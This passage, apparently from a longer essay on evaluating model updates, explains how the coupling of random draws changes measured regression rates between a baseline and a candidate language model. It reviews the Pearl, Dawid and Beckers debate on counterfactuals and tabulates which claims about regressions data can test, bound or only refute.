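A simulator can run both versions with the same random draws and record both outcomes, so the regression rate can be measured directly. However, what that rate measures depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events.

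In the earlier example, a vaccine lowered someone's risk of infection from 0.3 to 0.1, and the simulation infected them if their random draw was below their risk. Buffalo and colleagues list only three kinds of people in such a simulation: those infected either way, those the vaccine protects and those never infected. The rule excludes a fourth kind, people infected only because they were vaccinated.

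Another programmer could write the simulation so that vaccinated people are infected when their draw is above 0.9. Their risk is still 0.1, but now the vaccine harms the 10% of people with draws above 0.9 and protects the 30% with draws below 0.3. With independent draws for the two outcomes, the vaccine would harm 7% of people. All three programs give the right infection rates with and without the vaccine, so data on those rates can't show which program is correct, though medical knowledge might favour one.

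The same problem affects language models. In the earlier weekday example, the correct token was "Tuesday". The baseline gave Monday, Tuesday and Friday probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the improved candidate gave them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Sampling method | Regression rate | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse transform, with "Tuesday" first in the vocabulary | 0% | 10% |
| Gumbel-max | 2.7% | 12.7% |
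| Independent draws | 18% | 28% |
| Inverse transform, with "Tuesday" between "Monday" and "Friday" | 20% | 30% |

Reordering the vocabulary changes the regression rate from 0 to 20% without changing the probability of any answer. Sharing draws can produce slightly more regressions than independent sampling. If 3,000 coupled pairs contain no regression, the 3/n bound likewise applies only to the coupling that produced them.

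A regression rate measured this way can help find changed behaviour, but it isn't a property of the two models alone. Corvelo Benz and colleagues treat the coupled run as what another model would have produced with everything else equal. This is accurate for their causal model, but each row of the table in the weekday example would be a different causal model.

### Is there a fact about the other outcome?

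Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a claim like "this episode would have succeeded under the baseline" is definitely true or false. Pearl thinks it is, once we include every cause. With all other conditions fixed, there are only four possibilities: the episode succeeds with both versions, fails with both, succeeds only with the baseline, or succeeds only with the candidate. We use probabilities because we don't know all the conditions.

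Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objects that no one can observe what would have happened otherwise, or check assumptions about it, even though a study's conclusions may depend on them. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) makes a similar point about noise: the draws under two different interventions never occur together, so any claim about their joint distribution is in principle untestable. (In a simulator they can occur together, but only because the programmer has decided how.)

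Pearl replies that an assumption is either harmless, because it makes no practical difference, or testable by its consequences. For Pearl, saying that an aspirin cured someone's headache means predicting that aspirin will probably help that person again. Repeated trials can test this prediction, provided the person doesn't change.

Switching a user between versions several times will reveal a lasting cause, such as the user consistently understanding short answers better. But the token noise in each new run is independent of the noise in the last. Suppose both versions solve a prompt half the time. They might succeed on the same draws, or one might succeed on exactly the draws where the other fails. Ordinary reruns with independent draws would look identical in both cases.

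Pearl's dilemma largely removes the worry for release decisions, because expected future scores don't depend on the coupling. But a customer whose refund failed yesterday may ask whether the old version would have completed it. The answer could affect compensation, and no future experiment with new draws will settle it.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) agrees with Dawid that the joint distribution of the two outcomes is metaphysical, but not that each outcome's own distribution is. Data can contradict a claim that the candidate succeeds 70% of the time, but they can't determine how often it succeeds on the same episodes as the baseline.

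*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) offers a compromise. Pearl's method is right when the noise stands for something real in the world. But if a causal model already contains every real cause and the outcome is still random, nothing is left that could link the two possible outcomes, so Beckers treats them as independent. A prompt that both versions solve 90% of the time would then have a regression rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

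*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) applies this approach to language models. Beckers regards pseudorandom generators as implementation details that we should usually ignore. On that view, running two programs with a shared seed shows how they respond to the same numbers, but the result has no special status as evidence of what would have happened.

What the baseline would have done in a real episode depends partly on how the service was built. If a chat service computes each request's seed from the request's ID, the request would have had the same seed under the baseline, so rerunning the baseline with that seed and the same software shows what the customer would have received. If all requests instead draw from one random number generator, the baseline's different answers to earlier customers would have used different amounts of randomness, and this customer's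 request would probably have received different numbers. It is then more reasonable to model the two systems' outputs as independent draws.

Causes outside the system should be treated differently. A power cut at the payment company would have happened whichever version was running, so both versions should face it. In the earlier back-office example with easy and hard fault schedules, knowing the schedule narrows the possible regression rate from 0–30% to 0–20%. If we also treat the model's own sampling as independent, we get a single figure of 12%. The 0–20% range comes from data about a real cause, but the 12% also depends on Beckers's view of chance.

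### Which claims can data settle?

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) calls a counterfactual statement testable if experiments are enough to determine its probability. The table uses a similar standard and assumes unlimited data. "Refutable only" means data can prove a claim false but can't prove it true, except in special cases such as deterministic outcomes. "Boundable" means data limit the answer to a range.

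| Claim | Status | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The average score fell | Testable | Scores from each version on comparable cases |
| The candidate's score distribution is at least as good | Testable | The same, compared at every threshold |
| The success probability fell on this prompt | Testable | Many runs of each version on the prompt |
| The baseline succeeds on this prompt with this seed | Testable | A repeatable system that accepts the seed |
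| No user was harmed | Refutable only | A group whose success rate fell, or users who do better when they choose for themselves |
| Every user gained the same amount | Refutable only | Score distributions that differ by more than a uniform shift |
| Ranks are preserved | Refutable only | Groups or prompts that changed places |
| A certain share of episodes went worse | Boundable | Success rates, preferably for each prompt or group |
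| A certain share of episodes lost at least 5 points | Boundable | Full score distributions |
| Exactly 18% of episodes went worse, though both versions behave randomly | Dependent on assumptions | A justified coupling |
| This customer's failed refund would have succeeded under the baseline | Dependent on assumptions | The real causes of the failure, and how the service would have assigned its random draws |
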